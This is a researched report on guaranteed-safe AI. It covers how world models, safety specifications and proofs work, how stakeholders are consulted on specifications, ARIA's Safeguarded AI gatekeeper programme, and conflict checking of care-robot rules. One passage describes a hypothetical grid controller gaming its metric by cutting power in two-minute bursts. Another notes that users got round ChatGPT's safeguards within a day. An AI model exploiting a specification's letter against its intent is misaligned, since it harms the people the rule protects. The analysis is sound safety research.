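# Eliciting and Legitimating Safety Specifications from Human Stakeholders for Guaranteed-Safe AI

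## Safety specifications in guaranteed-safe AI and the people who must supply them

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which engineers try to prove mathematically that an AI system keeps within stated limits on harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The seventeen authors, who include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that AI developers mostly test for bad behaviour, fix what they find and release the product. Such testing can miss many problems. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, for example, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Regulators expect more from the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and the authors want them to expect more from the makers of high-risk AI too.

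Before anyone can prove that an AI system is safe, somebody must write a specification that states mathematically which effects of the system are acceptable. This is fairly easy for a program that must not crash. For a system that runs a power grid or ranks hospital patients by urgency, people disagree about what is acceptable, often for good reasons, and mathematics can't resolve that disagreement. Eliciting the specification from people and giving it legitimate authority over those it affects is work for social scientists, lawyers and the public at least as much as for mathematicians.

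### A grid controller with a proof

Suppose an AI controller runs part of an electricity grid. It can disconnect some customers when supply falls short of demand, and its owner wants to show that these forced disconnections will almost never happen. Under the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the owner needs three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would describe how demand, wind, breakdowns and the controller's commands change the state of the grid from hour to hour, and with what probabilities. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, such as a requirement that the chance of any forced disconnection in a year be at most one in a thousand. The *verifier* produces or checks a proof that the controller meets the specification, given the world model. The result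 is a *formal guarantee* that the chance of a forced disconnection will stay within that limit if the world model is accurate.

Engineers often write such specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or within a deadline. Probabilistic versions add a cap on how likely an event may be, so that the grid rule becomes:

P≤0.001 [ F≤8760 disconnection ]

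Here F≤8760 means "at some point within 8,760 hours", which is a year, and P≤0.001 is the cap. The line is short, and people chose every part of it: the number, the year, and above all what makes "disconnection" true. (One flat for thirty seconds? A hospital for an hour?)

The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much this condition weakens it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, one should believe that a system with a proof will meet its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a million per hour, the chance that the model fails at some point in a year (8,760 hours) could be almost 0.9%, nearly nine times the risk that the specification allows.

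*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives people a role in its definition of a guaranteed-safe system. The definition requires that the verifier give a quantitative guarantee, that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and that the specification encode "societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Because that deliberation is ideal rather than required, a company could set the risk limit by itself and the proof would still be valid. The paper covers proofs in far more detail than who should deliberate, or how. It does argue that a written specification makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outsiders can read it and challenge the assumptions behind it, which they cannot do with a training procedure that a developer keeps secret.

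### Eight ways to get a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues place the ways of creating a specification on a scale from 0 to 7 according to how much safety each would give if it worked, regardless of how easy it is. The right-hand column below applies each level to the imaginary grid controller.

| Level | Source of the specification | What it might mean for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers tune the controller on past data and state no limit |
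| 1 | A pool of human judges, going by intuition and preference | A panel looks at the controller's plans and says whether they seem safe |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Avoid cutting people off unless you must", as a language model reads it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The one-in-a-thousand formula |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | A formula protecting "vulnerable households", with a trained network to pick them out |
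| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and people audit | Several hundred AI-drafted rules on voltage, repairs and hospitals, each with a human reviewer |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full hand-written account of the harms that running a grid can do |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The same for electricity and for the rest of life |

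Level 3 is ordinary engineering. Designers of robots and drones routinely write rules about avoiding collisions or staying inside a safe region. Other useful specifications also need little philosophical work, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Level 7 is hard to see as a practical plan. The main open questions are at levels 4 to 6, where the rules have to cover concepts like harm or vulnerability and people must write or audit many of them.

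Specifying safety gets much harder in more open-ended settings. The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult for black-box models. Harm is also a vague concept, and people who agree on all the facts sometimes still disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

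Replacing the vague concept with something measurable can fail under strong optimisation. Suppose the grid's engineers count a disconnection only when the power is off for more than three minutes. On today's grid, that rule may match what customers mind quite well. But a controller that optimises hard under it could cut a street off for two minutes at a time, all evening, without breaking it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The specification therefore has to be more exact when the optimiser is stronger.

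Engineers can also try to learn the specification from data about what people choose or approve. But most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, fit many different sets of preferences equally well. The learned model is also typically unreadable, which makes it poorly suited to public auditing.

Specifying the whole system instead of its parts makes specifications easier to write. Nobody can define correct pedestrian recognition in logic, but engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian. AI systems can also help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and generating cases where two candidates differ. The last use looks the most promising for people without mathematical training, because they can compare concrete outcomes, such as two possible evenings on a power grid, instead of formulas.

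### A valid proof of the wrong rule

The controller with the two-minute trick would pass verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, but it would fail validation, which checks that the specification matches what people want and need. A computer can do verification, but validation requires comparing the formula with ideas in people's heads, which are often half-formed and differ from person to person.

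Researchers well outside the guaranteed-safe camp now treat this as a problem in its own right. In May 2026 Singapore convened AI safety experts from companies, universities, civil society and government institutes. The resulting consensus on research priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, places specification and validation together at the start of building a trustworthy system. The contributors note that a system can follow the letter of a rule and miss its point even when there is only one person to satisfy, whose wishes are clear and fixed. When there are many stakeholders, they disagree about how AI should behave, and the contributors say no method will make that disagreement go away. They suggest balancing the views in ways that people accept, as institutions already do by voting, and looking to existing law and ethical principles. They also warn of "pluralism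 washing", where technical methods for combining views distract from bias and unequal power. This advice is sensible but general. The contributors offer no procedure for agreeing on a safety specification, and they judge quantitative proofs not yet practical for the most advanced AI systems.

Validation with many stakeholders requires both *elicitation* and *legitimation*, which are easy to confuse. Elicitation means drawing requirements, limits and trade-offs out of people. Legitimation is the process by which a specification gains rightful authority over the people it affects. A grid company that interviews thousands of households and learns exactly what they fear from a blackout, but then sets the limit itself in a board meeting, has done elicitation without legitimation. If a parliament formally passes a limit, that gives the limit authority, but the parliament has skipped elicitation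 if it never asked what an hour without power does to someone on a ventilator at home.

### Proofs have become cheap

For a long time few people had reason to worry about any of this, because the proofs took so much work. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The same article reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, written by Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in a project with Theorem, a verification firm. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines.

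The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a tool runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications requiring that the code never crash on any input within set bounds, rather than just on the inputs tried. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points into the code, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. Where Claude found a bug, it patched the code and proved the patched version. Testers had missed some of those bugs for years. One, in an image decoder, took about 64 megabytes of input to trigger. Anthropic notes that each guarantee holds only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and that the work so far covers single-threaded programs for one family of chips, RISC-V, in a modelled Linux environment.

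People can rely on such proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) gave the reason ten months earlier in *Prediction*, which forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small piece of code that people have verified separately.

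Formal proof now takes less work in mathematics too. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that computers can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project by the researcher Tianyi Peng in which Claude completed the formalization in 11 days.

Both projects started with specifications that took almost no work to obtain, so they don't show that AI has made specifications easier to produce. People had already written the fuzz tests, everyone agrees that software shouldn't crash, and Fermat's theorem was stated in the seventeenth century. There is probably no comparable ready-made specification for who should lose power first in a shortage. Even for ordinary software, Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone must specify how an application should behave before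 an AI system can verify it, and designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once real people use it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They were writing on the blog of a verification company, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the library project supports it. As the work needed for a proof falls from twenty person-years to days, more companies will be able to prove their systems safe by almost any rule they choose, and the value of the guarantee will then depend largely on the rule.

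### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder that Parliament created to back ambitious technical work, was early to take up the human side of safety specifications. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use world models, specifications and proofs to keep other AI systems safe in domains such as energy, transport and healthcare. David Dalrymple, the first author of the framework paper, directed the programme.

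ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), published in October, was a call for proposals on "sociotechnical integration". ARIA offered £3.4m to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months, and sought economists, lawyers and social and political scientists. Several of the open problems concern specifications directly. ARIA wanted tools that would let representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and bargaining methods for irreconcilable differences. It also wanted ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. The other problems were broader, ranging from the internal governance of AI laboratories to the sharing of economic gains.

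ARIA funded six teams, the most that the call allowed, and the agency names them on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the programme. Two of them work squarely on how a group arrives at a specification. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill at the University of Warwick applies social choice theory, the mathematics of combining preferences, to people's views on safety. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a field around better formal models of society, which is at least a neighbouring subject. The other grants went further afield:

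- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies the governance of organisations that do advanced AI research.
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, look for ways to verify safety while preserving privacy.

ARIA had planned a competition to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need. Dalrymple stopped it shortly before applications closed and explained why in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and he expected many of the capabilities that the money was meant to buy to arrive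 soon anyway. The programme would instead focus on a wider set of tools for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework paper, was programme director and had published a new statement of the programme's aims. *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the £18m went to the tools, more than five times the amount of the sociotechnical grants. Ammann adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient. She still lists eliciting and combining preferences among the open problems. She wants specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", a demanding standard that nobody yet knows how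 to test. The question grows more pressing as proofs scale up, she argues, because what people have to take on trust shrinks to the specifications and the assumptions around them.

The first applications, however, are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. That order makes sense because AI has made cyberattacks a more urgent threat and software gives quick feedback. But cybersecurity is close to the easiest case for studying how people agree on a specification, since operators, customers and regulators all want the firewall to keep intruders out. They are harder to reconcile over what a power grid should do in a shortage. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to get to such cases.

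The 2024 call also announced a second phase of sociotechnical work, with £1m to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. ARIA expected to open this phase around late 2026 but does not appear to have done so. On 3 December 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants listed only one open call, for cybersecurity. In May, Ammann had described the whole tooling area, which includes the sociotechnical work, as "fully funded", with money left to allocate only for applications. It is unclear whether ARIA still has the £1m set aside.

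## Which choices need agreement, and from whom

Capping the yearly chance of a forced disconnection at one in a thousand involves at least six decisions, and people who accept one of them may object strongly to another. Anyone who plans to consult the public on such a rule should first separate these decisions, because responses to the rule as a whole will mostly show whether people favour safety in general.

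### Six choices in one grid rule

| Choice | What measurement can settle | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | How long medical equipment, heating and food last without power | How long a cut must be before it counts, and for whom |
| Period | When in the year shortages are likely | Whether a quiet summer can make up for a dangerous January |
| Baseline | How often today's grid cuts people off | Whether today's record is a fair standard, even for villages with a bad supply |
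| Probability | What the controller can achieve, and at what cost | How small a chance is small enough |
| Exceptions | How often severe storms and emergency orders occur | Whether cuts on those days should count |
| Remaining risk | Which streets would lose power | Whether to spread the cuts evenly or spare some people |

The choice of who bears the remaining risk is the easiest to miss, because the formula has no symbol for it. Suppose a shortage comes once in a thousand years and forces the controller to cut off one street in a thousand. One controller picks the street at random, so each street runs a risk of one in a million per year. Another always picks the same street, perhaps because its switch is the cheapest to operate, so that street runs a risk of one in a thousand per year and the other streets run none. Both controllers satisfy the formula, so a verifier would pass both.

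### Facts, values and mixtures

A question of fact is one that enough measurement would settle, such as how often the wind drops on January evenings. People could agree on every measurement and still disagree on a question of value, such as whether to spread power cuts evenly or to spare the vulnerable.

In the guaranteed-safe scheme, most purely factual questions belong in the world model, so nearly all the choices left in the specification are about values, or about both values and facts.

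A grid company might count a power cut as a harm only if it lasts more than six hours, because most homes come to little harm before then. A five-hour cut could kill someone who depends on a ventilator with a four-hour battery, yet it would not count. Better data on batteries would show how many people are in this position, but the company would still have to decide whether to set the limit for the typical household or the most fragile one.

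Mixed questions are easily mistaken for technical ones because the answer is usually a number with a unit, and finding it takes an expert. That expert may then settle the value part without noticing. An engineer who copies the six-hour line from the company's old fault reports does not intend to make a moral judgement, and the six looks just like a physical constant in the finished formula.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) gives a worked example where all three kinds of question arise within a minute. AI agents run an office building on a summer afternoon. The grid's agent asks the building to cut demand by 120 kilowatts between two and four o'clock, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. The operator's agent can save power by letting the rooms warm up, but the service schedule sets a comfort band of 21 to 26°C, which the tenants'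 agent may relax by one degree in return for payment. How fast the rooms warm up is a fact, and the comfort band is a value the parties agreed on in advance.

The mixed question is how much to trust the temperature forecast. The verifier tests each plan against the pessimistic edge of the forecast's margin of error, so the operator's agent has to scale its plan back from 150 kilowatts to 120 and cool the building beforehand. A less strict test might have passed the first plan, and the occupants would have borne the extra risk of a hot afternoon. The tenants' agent represents the occupants under the lease, but leases are normally contracts between companies, so the people who work in the building may have had no part in agreeing the temperature band.

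### The affected and the subject

Political theorists have two main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. The *all-subjected principle* gives a say only to people subject to the decision's authority, such as residents bound by a country's laws.

The person on the ventilator has a very strong claim to a say under the all-affected principle, since few people have more to lose from a power cut. But the principle has no obvious stopping point. A rule that puts homes before factories affects the factories' workers, their customers abroad and the shops where the workers spend their wages. The principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on which rule the group chooses, and somebody has to pick the group before it can choose. The principle by itself also doesn't give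 more weight to someone whose ventilator stops than to someone whose freezer thaws.

The all-subjected principle has a clearer boundary, but it fits a power grid awkwardly because a controller cuts off households' power by opening a switch, without giving them any orders. Households do seem subject to the law that allows the company to open the switch. But the person on the ventilator is subject to that law in exactly the same way as millions of other residents, and a vote among all of them could easily go against the few who depend on medical equipment. People across a border whose supply depends on the same grid would have no say.

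Affectedness is probably a good guide to whose harms a specification should cover and whom its drafters should listen to, but subjection is probably a better guide to who should have a formal vote. Who may make the final decision is a separate dispute.

Drafters can more easily find the affected parties by starting from the choices in the rule than from a list of well-known organisations. For each choice, they can ask who would be harmed if they got it wrong. For a severe-storm exception, that includes people whose equipment cannot run through a storm, and the carers and hospitals who would have to take over. One household can contain several parties: the patient, the relative who changes the batteries at night and the person who pays the bill. A survey of bill-payers may reach only the last of these. Some affected parties can't be found in advance, such as people who will come home from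 hospital with a ventilator next year, so a patients' group or a doctor has to speak for them.

### Whom ARIA's applications teams asked

In August 2024, two months before its call on sociotechnical integration, ARIA's applications call offered £5.4m to about ten teams to prepare uses of Safeguarded AI in fields such as power dispatch, medical devices and healthcare triage. Product developers would study what customers needed, elicit requirements and draft specifications by hand. A second track was for the customers themselves, whom ARIA also called end users. By this it meant organisations that operate in the field, such as the company that runs a power grid. A person whose ventilator depends on that grid is not an end user in this sense, and the call did not require teams to talk to her.

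Teams had to map stakeholders, and ARIA's reviewers would consider whether a proposal identified major ethical, legal and regulatory risks. ARIA itself settled one question of value by requiring that specifications for the supply of vaccines and drugs be based on public-health outcomes rather than profits. It left collective deliberation to the separate sociotechnical teams.

This division of labour makes some sense for a pilot, because there is little point in consulting the public about a controller that no operator would use. But ARIA planned to use the pilots' specifications as benchmarks for the whole programme, so a few companies' choices could have influenced work well beyond the pilots. It also planned to keep the specification information that teams shared inside the programme unless the source agreed to release it. That restriction is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple and colleagues'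 hope that outsiders could read and challenge a written specification.

Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The one closest to the grid example is SAGEflex, which Thomas Morstyn leads at Oxford. It uses AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, and its plans included "rigorous safety specifications". Morstyn said he wanted to give power system operators the confidence to adopt such AI. The project was due to finish in May 2026, and its aims include gathering "application-side requirements", according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page.

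SAGEflex does not appear to have published anything on whom it consulted. Its research group's page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two key outputs, both technical. In one, *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) train a separate neural network for each device to act on local observations while staying within the distribution network's physical limits. Engineers can specify limits of that kind without asking any household, but not how cold a flat may get when the grid turns down its heat pump.

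The fullest account of consultation comes from SAILS, a medicine supply project run by the start-up HASH. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH held more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies, partly to collect "critical safety criteria". An early write-up by Pickering (2025), *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*, drew on over 35 leaders and practitioners. HASH does not mention interviewing any patients.

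These experts were the right people to ask for many purposes. HASH found that much of the reasoning behind decisions, including when staff may bend a rule, exists only in experts' heads. Professionals can also say which products must stay between 2 and 8°C. But whether a batch that got too warm is still fit for use is a question of both fact and values, because it depends partly on how much doubt is tolerable.

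Other criteria in the report are harder to leave to the industry. HASH wants a system that never moves stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower one, and that avoids "disproportionate harm" to particular regions or groups of patients. Somebody has to decide which destinations have priority and what counts as disproportionate harm. HASH would set priorities using data on how badly patients need a product, as well as the value of the shipment and the penalties for late delivery. These choices would matter in a case described by the research lab Ink & Switch, where vaccine demand surges in a pandemic while a factory is short of staff, and planners have to share out scarce stock without leaving one region short. Patients in a region given lower priority would probably want to know whether a contractual penalty contributed to that decision.

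The other healthcare-related projects have disclosed less. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a system with mathematical safeguards to recommend trial designs to researchers. The announcement does not mention consulting the patients who would enrol in those trials. The public record of a project by AstraZeneca and Birmingham, the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*, gives little beyond its dates and funder. The teams may have held conversations they have not published. ARIA had planned a second phase in which two to four teams would move towards products for real use, which might have made more of this public. It dropped that phase when the programme turned to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish.

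### Vagueness and the right to object

Better mathematics would not have spared these teams the work of asking people. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that "safe" is vague in the way that "heap" is vague. If someone takes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, no particular grain seems to turn it into something else. The authors describe three ways of dealing with such vagueness, and find each of them incomplete:

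- **A hidden boundary exists, and more information would reveal it.** In AI this view supports learning people's preferences from their behaviour, as Stuart Russell proposed before he co-wrote the guaranteed-safe framework. But some behaviour is hard to observe, and watching it can be intrusive. A ventilator's electricity use, for instance, reveals nothing about what happens when it stops.
- **Human values are too varied for any single scheme to capture.** People who hold this view often refuse a system outright. It is unclear how refusal alone would lead to something better.
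- **A word means whatever a community agrees that it means.** This encourages agreed measures, such as tests for bias. But communities differ, so designers or stakeholders still have to choose between their definitions.

The remaining choices are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. The two options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. Sparing homes with medical equipment from power cuts and sharing the cuts evenly may be such a pair. People have to choose between them, because calculation cannot settle the question, and a formula can then record their choice.

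This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine could discover the right specification by itself. It is weaker against guaranteed-safe AI as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, because they already want deliberation to set the criteria for risk. The main disagreement is about timing, since a proof needs a fixed specification, whereas Dobbe and colleagues expect new hard choices to arise throughout design and use.

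They therefore want channels for dissent at every stage. At the start, stakeholders should help define the problem, including who the system is for. During modelling, they should be able to challenge what the model includes and leaves out, and if dissent persists, not building the system should remain an option. Before launch, developers should test the system against stakeholders' own concerns as well as the formal criteria. Once it is running, people need both "exit", a real possibility of leaving, and "voice", a way to raise concerns in their own terms and see proposals tested. Hardly anyone can leave a power grid, least of all someone on a ventilator, so she has to rely almost entirely on voice.

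A process that anyone can join and reopen may never end, because each new group brings new objections. If persistent dissent is enough to stop a system, any party can block it by continuing to object. A well-funded company can use the same channels as a patients' group to delay a rule it dislikes. During the delay, the grid keeps cutting people off under the old rules, which may be worse for the people the process is meant to protect.

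Dobbe and colleagues recognize this danger, and name the tension between inclusion and resolution as the first dilemma of any project. They propose settling in advance only the questions that would otherwise prevent the system from working, and leaving the rest for stakeholders to judge as they come up. On the grid, drafters might have to decide before launch whether the controller may ever cut off a home with a ventilator, while the order in which it cuts off other streets could wait for a review after the first winter. That would keep the initial agenda short. But deciding which questions can wait is itself a mixed question, and an operator in a hurry will be tempted to postpone the awkward ones. A published list of the open choices, with a deadline for each and a way for outsiders to request additions, would make that harder.

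## Turning stakeholders' concerns into formal rules

A verifier cannot use a list of open choices, so somebody has to turn "help people who fall" and "respect a refusal" into statements about events a machine can detect and deadlines it can meet. One of the most fully worked-out methods comes from researchers centred on the universities of York and Toronto. They classify the norms a machine should respect as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC). *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process and applies it to a care robot.

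SLEEC rules state what a system must or must not do, and by when. They cannot cap the probability of an event, so they could not express the one-in-a-thousand limit on power cuts. But they are well suited to exceptions, such as "unless someone in the house depends on a ventilator".

### From a principle to a rule

The robot is a prototype from a project called ALMI. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if it finds the person on the floor or if there is a fire. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define these tasks. The method then goes as follows:

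1. List what the robot can detect and do. It can recognise a person on the floor, for example, and call for support. Some capabilities bring their own problems, as a camera does for the privacy of the user and any visitors.
2. Choose the principles that bear on those capabilities. The team can draw on laws, professional codes, ethical theory, religious doctrine and custom, and on input from experts and the public. For a fall, the main principles are doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy.
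3. Find a proxy for each principle, meaning something the robot can observe or do that stands in for it. The robot cannot detect autonomy, but it can recognise whether the person agrees to a call, so assent becomes the proxy.
4. Write rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless some condition holds".
5. Have a computer check the rules against one another.
6. Take any faults back to the stakeholders, who may change a rule or ask for a new capability, and then check again.

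If the stakeholders cannot agree, or the rules call for something nobody can build, the project should stop. Calinescu and colleagues count stopping as a good outcome, and Dobbe and colleagues likewise want "don't build it" to remain an option.

Many of the moral judgments are made in choosing the proxies, where they are easy to miss. A confused person may refuse help that she would have wanted if she were thinking more clearly, but the robot will still record a refusal.

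*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) discusses the standard example in this field, a nursing-home robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If she is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. Applying this rule requires a definition of "undressed". In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026), the user scores each kind of clothing from 0 to 1 and sets a threshold for counting as dressed. With the paper's example threshold of 0.8, a nightgown alone is enough (0.8), and so is a shirt with trousers (0.4 + 0.5), but one sock and a hat are not (0.12 + 0.11).

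The rules define distress using age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. A user who is miserable but has a normal pulse might not count as distressed, so the curtains would stay shut. She can set her own threshold for clothing, but the heart-rate ranges come from general medical guidance.

The word "unless" can also mislead. Most people would take "the robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" to mean that it keeps them closed if she is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence suggests this but does not mean it. Logically, "A unless B" means that A holds if B is false, and leaves open what happens if B is true. The SLEEC language uses "unless" in this logical sense. Suppose a lawyer writes that a robot must start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. She may think she has banned dressing people in front of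 an open window, but she has only removed the ten-minute deadline. To ban it, she has to add "then do not start dressing".

### A fall and a smoke alarm

The care robot's sample rules, with the names of events slightly shortened, are:

```
Meal:   when MealTime then TellUser within 10 minutes
        unless userBusy then RemindLater

Smoke:  when SmokeAlarm then CallSupport within 2 minutes

Fall:   when PersonOnFloor then CallSupport within 4 minutes
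        unless (not personAssents)
        then not CallSupport within 4 minutes
```

Each rule looks reasonable. The fall rule sends help quickly to someone who wants it, and gives someone who doesn't four minutes without a call. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call between minute 1 and minute 3, but the fall rule forbids any call until minute 4.

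```
Minutes after the fall   0     1     2     3     4     5
No call after refusal    |=======================|
Alarm at 1: call due           |===========|
Alarm at 3: call due                       |===========|
```

The robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds at any point in the first two minutes after the fall, because the whole period allowed for the call then lies inside the ban. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can still obey both by calling between minutes 4 and 5. (These times follow the paper's table of rules. Its prose gives the ban as three minutes instead of four.)

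A checking tool can find this conflict automatically. It translates the rules into a formal language for sequences of timed events and searches for a sequence that makes it impossible to obey them all. The tool can show that the conflict exists and how it arises, but it cannot determine whether a refusal should ever delay a rescue. That question matters even when the rules are consistent. With the alarm at minute 3, the tool finds no conflict, yet the robot must wait a full minute before calling for help in a possible fire.

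Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban from four minutes to one, so that the robot always has time to call if an alarm follows a fall. But then, even when there is no fire, the robot could call against a fallen person's wishes after one minute. The stakeholders could instead keep the four minutes and add an exception for smoke, which would remove the conflict without weakening refusals at other times. The paper's description of the robot in operation is closer to this second solution, because a smoke alarm overrides the ban at once, but the revised rules contain no such exception.

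The one-minute ban also leaves a rarer conflict. If the alarm sounded 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called, the smoke rule says it must call within 30 seconds, but the refusal bars it from calling for 60. A robot that always calls promptly would avoid this, but the rules don't require that.

The fall rule has a worse fault. It forbids the robot from calling for help when a person is unconscious, because it treats her inability to assent as a refusal. Applying the ban only if the person is responsive would fix this, but the robot then needs a way to find out whether she is, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to recognise a reply. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications, this moves the rule from level 3 towards level 4, where neural networks link human concepts to physical states. It also raises new questions for the stakeholders, such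 as how long the robot should wait for an answer and whether a groan counts as one.

Once the rules are settled, engineers build them into the robot and verify the design. In one candidate design, the robot finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency. The verification tool produces a sequence in which a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. She agrees to a call, but the robot takes five minutes to make it, a minute longer than the rule allows. The engineers then have to change the design, but nobody needs to reconsider the rule.

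### Four faults that a computer can look for

Researchers call these automated searches *well-formedness checks*. The main ones cover four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the checker establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, nothing the system does next can satisfy every rule | The smoke alarm sounds a minute after a person falls and refuses help |
| Redundancy | It is impossible to break this rule while obeying the others | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing if other rules require a signal at once and opening within 20 minutes of the signal |
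| Insufficiency | The system can obey every rule and still do something that the stakeholders want to prevent | A person refuses help and then loses consciousness, and no rule ever requires a call |
| Over-restrictiveness | The system cannot obey every rule and still do its job | A robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay with the person for 30 |

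Even the repaired fall rule is insufficient. It depends on the person's assent and responsiveness at the moment the robot detects her on the floor. If she refuses, the robot no longer has a duty to call unless it registers a new fall.

The checker can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs a written statement of what the system must prevent or achieve. For example, it can detect that the rules leave an unconscious person without help only if someone has thought of that case and specified that she should get help. This may be the easiest place for patients and carers to contribute, because they can describe what might go wrong in ordinary words and leave the formula to someone else. No check can show when they have thought of enough cases. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem and want formal criteria for when to stop.

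### Tests of the checking tools

In its main evaluation, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) applied the checks to nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a hospital triage system and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. The stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool LEGOS-SLEEC then checked for anything they had missed, which took less than a minute per system.

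It found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency that the stakeholders accepted as real. They dismissed six other insufficiency warnings as false alarms. The accepted faults add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. Its record of repairs covers 63, one of which the stakeholders classed as too complex.

More than half of the faults were gaps, and 60% of the repairs added a rule. So the tool mostly helped people notice cases they had left out. It also found conflicts that a reader would probably miss, since each depended on a particular combination of two or three out of 20 to 33 conditions. The tool highlights the cause of each fault in the rules, so stakeholders don't have to read a logical proof (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025).

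All eight stakeholders were among the paper's authors, a serious weakness in the evidence that the paper acknowledges. They did not develop the tool, but they were hardly typical users. The study had no control group, and no stakeholder had the role of a patient or a person living with one of these robots.

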